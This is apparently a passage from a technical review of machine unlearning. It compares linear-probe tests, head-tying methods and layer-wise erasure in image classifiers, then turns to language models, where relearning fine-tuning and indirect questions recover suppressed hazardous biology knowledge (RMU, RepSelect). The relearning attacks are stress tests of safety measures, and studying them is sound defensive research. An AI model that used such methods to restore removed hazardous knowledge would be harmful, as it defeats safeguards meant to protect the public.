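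For this reason, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a "forgetting gap" as the probe's accuracy on the unlearned network minus its accuracy on the retrained one. On CIFAR-10, the gap is about 15 points for random labels and SalUn, but negative for SCRUB and NegGrad+.

On single CIFAR-100 classes, every gap is negative because the retrained network's probe is more accurate on the removed class than the original network's. This may be because the retrained network has fitted the retained training images more tightly than the forgotten ones, which would make the probe assign too large a region to the removed class. Consistent with this, the probe was two points less accurate on retained classes than the network's own head.

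When Gao and colleagues removed 10 or 20 classes, every gap was positive, and the largest was 31 points. Their summary that probes recover "near-original accuracy" holds for some methods and settings, but removing many classes at once gives stronger evidence of leftover information.

The baseline also varies between laboratories. In experiments that remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, Seo and colleagues report a probe result of 65.4% for the retrained network, Gao and colleagues report 77.4%, and Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) report 91.8% in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. A probe result of 80% for an unlearned network would count as a failure in the first experiment and a success in the third.

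Yu, Zeng and colleagues studied vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different features of the same examples and exchange representations instead of raw data. Methods that passed output tests had forgetting gaps of up to 15.4 points. When they removed randomly chosen samples instead of a class, the linear probe did no better than chance. This is weak evidence of removal, because the probe relies on features the forgotten examples share, and randomly chosen samples share little.

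Training a probe also requires real, labelled examples, which an outsider may not have. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) therefore also measures how much someone can recover using only the released model and synthetic inputs.

### Tying the head to the features

To stop the forgetting from happening only in the head, Gao and colleagues replace the head's weights with the centred class averages of the current features. They recompute the weights after each epoch and freeze them in between. Training can no longer reverse one weight vector in the head, so the unlearning loss has to move the features. The table compares the ordinary methods with these modified versions on one removed CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy is in per cent.

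| Method | Output, ordinary | Output, tied head | Probe, ordinary | Probe, tied head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.0 | 80.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 78.1 | 92.6 | 84.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.8 | 74.8 | 60.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 12.9 | 85.3 | 31.2 |

Accuracy on retained classes stayed between 91.8% and 94.3%, so the change did little harm there. The change removed a lot of information with UNSIR, some with SCRUB, and not much with the others. Two of the five modified methods have probe accuracy well above the retrained network's 77.4%, although Gao and colleagues write that the modified methods are consistently lower than retraining.

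With random labels, the modified network still classifies four fifths of the removed class correctly. A developer could delete that class from the head, but this would again be last-layer unlearning. If the aim is to imitate retraining, UNSIR removes too much, because its features describe the removed class much worse than those of a network that never trained on it.

### What a probe finds after separation or merging

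A simple model used by Yu, Zeng and colleagues indicates how separation affects a probe. Suppose forgotten and retained features form two round clouds of equal size, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres are a distance $D$ apart. The best linear classifier then has an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Accuracy is 50% when the centres coincide, 84% at a distance of $2\sigma$ and 99.9% at $6\sigma$. Moving a forgotten class into a distant cluster of its own therefore makes it easier for a probe to pick out, even if the head never predicts that class again.

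Merging reduces $D$, which is how MUDA came within a percentage point of the retrained network's probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. MUDA also came close to the retrained network on a finer distinction. Seo and colleagues trained networks on 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, removed one class from a group, and then trained a probe to recognise that class. The probe's accuracy was 60.6% for the original network, 49.2% for the retrained one and 48.8% for MUDA.

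The importance of a positive probe result depends on what the developer wanted to remove. In image classification, that is the identity of the class. In a language model, it may be facts about a subject that the model should still recognise. If RMU moved every forgotten token exactly to its fixed target, a probe could identify a passage as hazardous, but it could not read any particular fact from the vectors because they would all be the same. Separation can therefore leave the class detectable by a probe and still make facts harder to use, and CLReg did slow relearning.

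### What remains in earlier layers

Changing the representation at one layer can leave earlier layers untouched. RMU updates only three layers, so the layers before them compute the same vectors as in the original model. Later layers receive no other information about the input, so everything the original model computed about a text after that point came from these vectors and its later weights. Restoring the changed weights would restore the original model.

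Habbati and colleagues investigated where class unlearning changes a network. They compared SalUn, which updated half the weights, with the same training applied to a random half and to all the weights. On CIFAR-10, all three versions reduced forget accuracy to 0%, and their probe accuracies were within 0.2 points of one another. SalUn's probe accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 91.8% for retraining.

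They argue that the choice of weights made so little difference because the gradient was already concentrated in the same part of the network. About 92% of its squared size came from the last two of the four groups of layers and the head. The first three groups hardly changed, and the forgotten images still formed a compact cluster.

To test this explanation, they froze the last group and the head and trained only the earlier layers, which contain a quarter of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, but the probe recognised 96.8% of the removed CIFAR-10 class. The model could therefore forget at the output without changes to its late layers, but restricting the changes to early layers did not remove the information about the class. In these experiments, that information remained because the random-label objective rewards only wrong outputs.

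They also averaged the features of five forgotten images and tested whether other forgotten images lay nearest to that average. On CIFAR-100, SalUn reduced this test's success rate from 67.9% to 25.5%, the same as for retraining. But a linear probe still recognised 92.5% of the forgotten class, against 87.4% for retraining, so an auditor who ran only the averaging test would have approved the network. These results come from one architecture and two datasets of small images.

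*Erase at the Core* changes the objective and applies it at several depths. Its method, EC, attaches small extra networks after the first three of a ResNet-50's four stages. At each stage it trains for retained accuracy and lowers

$$L=-\frac{1}{|F|\,|R|}\sum_{i\in F}\sum_{j\in R}\frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\tau}=-\frac{\bar z_F^{\,\top}\bar z_R}{\tau},$$

where the $z$ are features scaled to length 1 and $\bar z_F$ and $\bar z_R$ are their averages over the forget and retain sets. The second form follows because the sums separate. The loss therefore pulls all forgotten images towards one average direction and does not specify which retained class each should join. Later stages have larger weights in the total.

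The table gives results for removing 100 random ImageNet classes. CKA compares each network with the original on test images of the forgotten classes. The residual-information index estimates how much the features still reveal about the forgotten labels, on a scale where the original network scores 1 and the retrained network 0. The index can be negative, so the table gives its absolute value. Accuracy is the percentage of test images from the retained classes that the network classifies correctly.

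| Network | CKA with original | Residual information | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 76.5 |
| Retrained | 0.862 | 0 | 77.6 |
| DELETE | 0.972 | 0.726 | 77.2 |
| Contrastive Unlearning | 0.695 | 0.403 | 75.5 |
| EC | 0.387 | 0.051 | 73.8 |

EC's score on the residual-information index is very close to that of retraining, but EC loses nearly three points of accuracy. Its advantage was smaller in other tests, with an index of 0.291 on CIFAR-100 and 0.477 for a transformer on ImageNet. *Erase at the Core* offers no formal guarantee of erasure.

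The CKA result is harder to count as a success. EC's features differ from the original's far more than the retrained network's do, but the paper counts every reduction in CKA as an improvement, because its overall score is a harmonic mean of nine measures that include 100 minus CKA in per cent. The retrained network would score about 57 by that formula, below EC's 86 and even below SalUn's 60, although SalUn's accuracy on the retained training images was only 40%. The paper also measured CKA and the index only within the last stage, so it provides no direct evidence of what EC removed from the three earlier stages.

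### Suppressed recall and relearning in language models

There are more ways to bring out suppressed knowledge in language models than in classifiers, and one is to ask a different question. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models after unlearning well-known people such as Elon Musk. A Qwen model no longer reproduced the forgotten text, but it still correctly answered 58–69% of the benchmark's questions about associated knowledge, and its written reasoning usually still identified the person. A Llama model forgot more, mainly because unlearning damaged it overall.

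A relearning test also changes the weights. The tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on material related to the forgotten subject, then asks it about facts missing from that material. If its answers are correct, fine-tuning cannot have supplied the facts, so the model must still have held them in some form. The airplane classifiers that recovered sooner than retrained ones are a similar case.

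Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, propose an explanation for fast relearning. They found the directions along which hazardous biology text varies most in the activations entering the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variance of harmless text from the same field. These directions corresponded to common words and broad terms such as "virus", while directions with less variance corresponded to specialised content.

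Unlearning that changes the top directions damages performance on harmless text because of entanglement. The argument is that it is also easy to reverse, because fine-tuning on related text changes those directions too. Among the main directions analysed, the top 50 received 34% of a simulated attacker's weight change and 33–41% of the change made by older unlearning methods, but about 6% of the change made by RepSelect.

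One of their figures fits this account poorly. Forgotten text varies about four times as much as retained text along the top directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the bottom ones. By that ratio, the top directions are more specific to the forgotten text.

RepSelect weakens the top directions instead of deleting them. It computes the weight gradient on forgotten text and finds the gradient's largest singular values $\lambda_i$. It then multiplies the component along each value's direction by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value it keeps. If the singular values are 10, 2 and 1, the first two components shrink to 10% and 50% of their size, and the third is unchanged. RepSelect applies this scaling to both the activations and the gradients at each layer's output.

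Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that divides each direction by its variance on retained text. This is another form of the best update $H^{-1}f/\alpha$ from the earlier calculation, because both divide forgetting by the damage to retained data. Their main experiments use the older filter, which takes its directions from the forgotten text.

One experiment compared RepSelect with five other methods, including RMU, on three models and five datasets. Training stopped once a model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a small fixed amount. The drop in average token probability on the forgotten answers, relative to the original model, was measured after relearning. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, this drop was 4 to 40 times as large for RepSelect as for the best alternative.

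Those ratios should be interpreted with care, because some of the alternatives achieved almost nothing to begin with. On the biology questions, RMU and NPO barely reduced the probability before reaching the damage limit, so the comparison reflects how efficiently they forget more than how deeply. The results for abusive text on Llama-3.1-8B are more informative, because other methods matched RepSelect before relearning, and relearning then completely undid their effect.

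RepSelect's result for abusive text was modest. Relearning raised the probability from 0.128 to 0.178 on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas for biology it rose only from 0.017 to 0.033. Sondej and colleagues point out that the 13% reduction per token for abusive text compounds to 99.9% over a 50-token answer. That figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can be abusive in many others.

In another test, an attacker who knew how RepSelect works restricted fine-tuning to the directions it changes. This attacker recovered less of the forgotten information than one who fine-tuned normally. The result supports the method, although restricting the updates may also have weakened the attack.

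### When suppression may be enough

Some purposes do not require removing the information from the model. Seo and colleagues argue that outputs matter most in generative models, because the generated text or image can itself be sensitive, while a classifier's scores usually reveal little and its features reveal more. A company that hosts a language model and lets users send only text can therefore prevent much of the harm by blocking sensitive output, as long as the block also covers indirect questions.

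Even with only text access, results differ widely between methods. Sondej and colleagues put examples from the forgotten subject into the prompt and measured accuracy on the biology questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.7% before unlearning, 29.4% after RMU and 0.1% after RepSelect. If the questions kept WMDP's four options, 0.1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model would have largely stopped giving valid answers. For a hosted model, that may be acceptable on this subject.

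Published weights are a harder case, because anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot withdraw them. Slower recovery still helps if it means an attacker needs more data, skill or computing power. It helps less against a determined group, which needs to succeed only once and can then share the restored model.

For personal data, the risk from any remaining trace depends on who can access the representations. A trace inside a classifier that never leaves the company's servers may pose little of the extraction risk that concerns the European Data Protection Board. In vertical federated learning, however, organisations routinely send each other representations, so a partner could train a probe on them without attacking the model.
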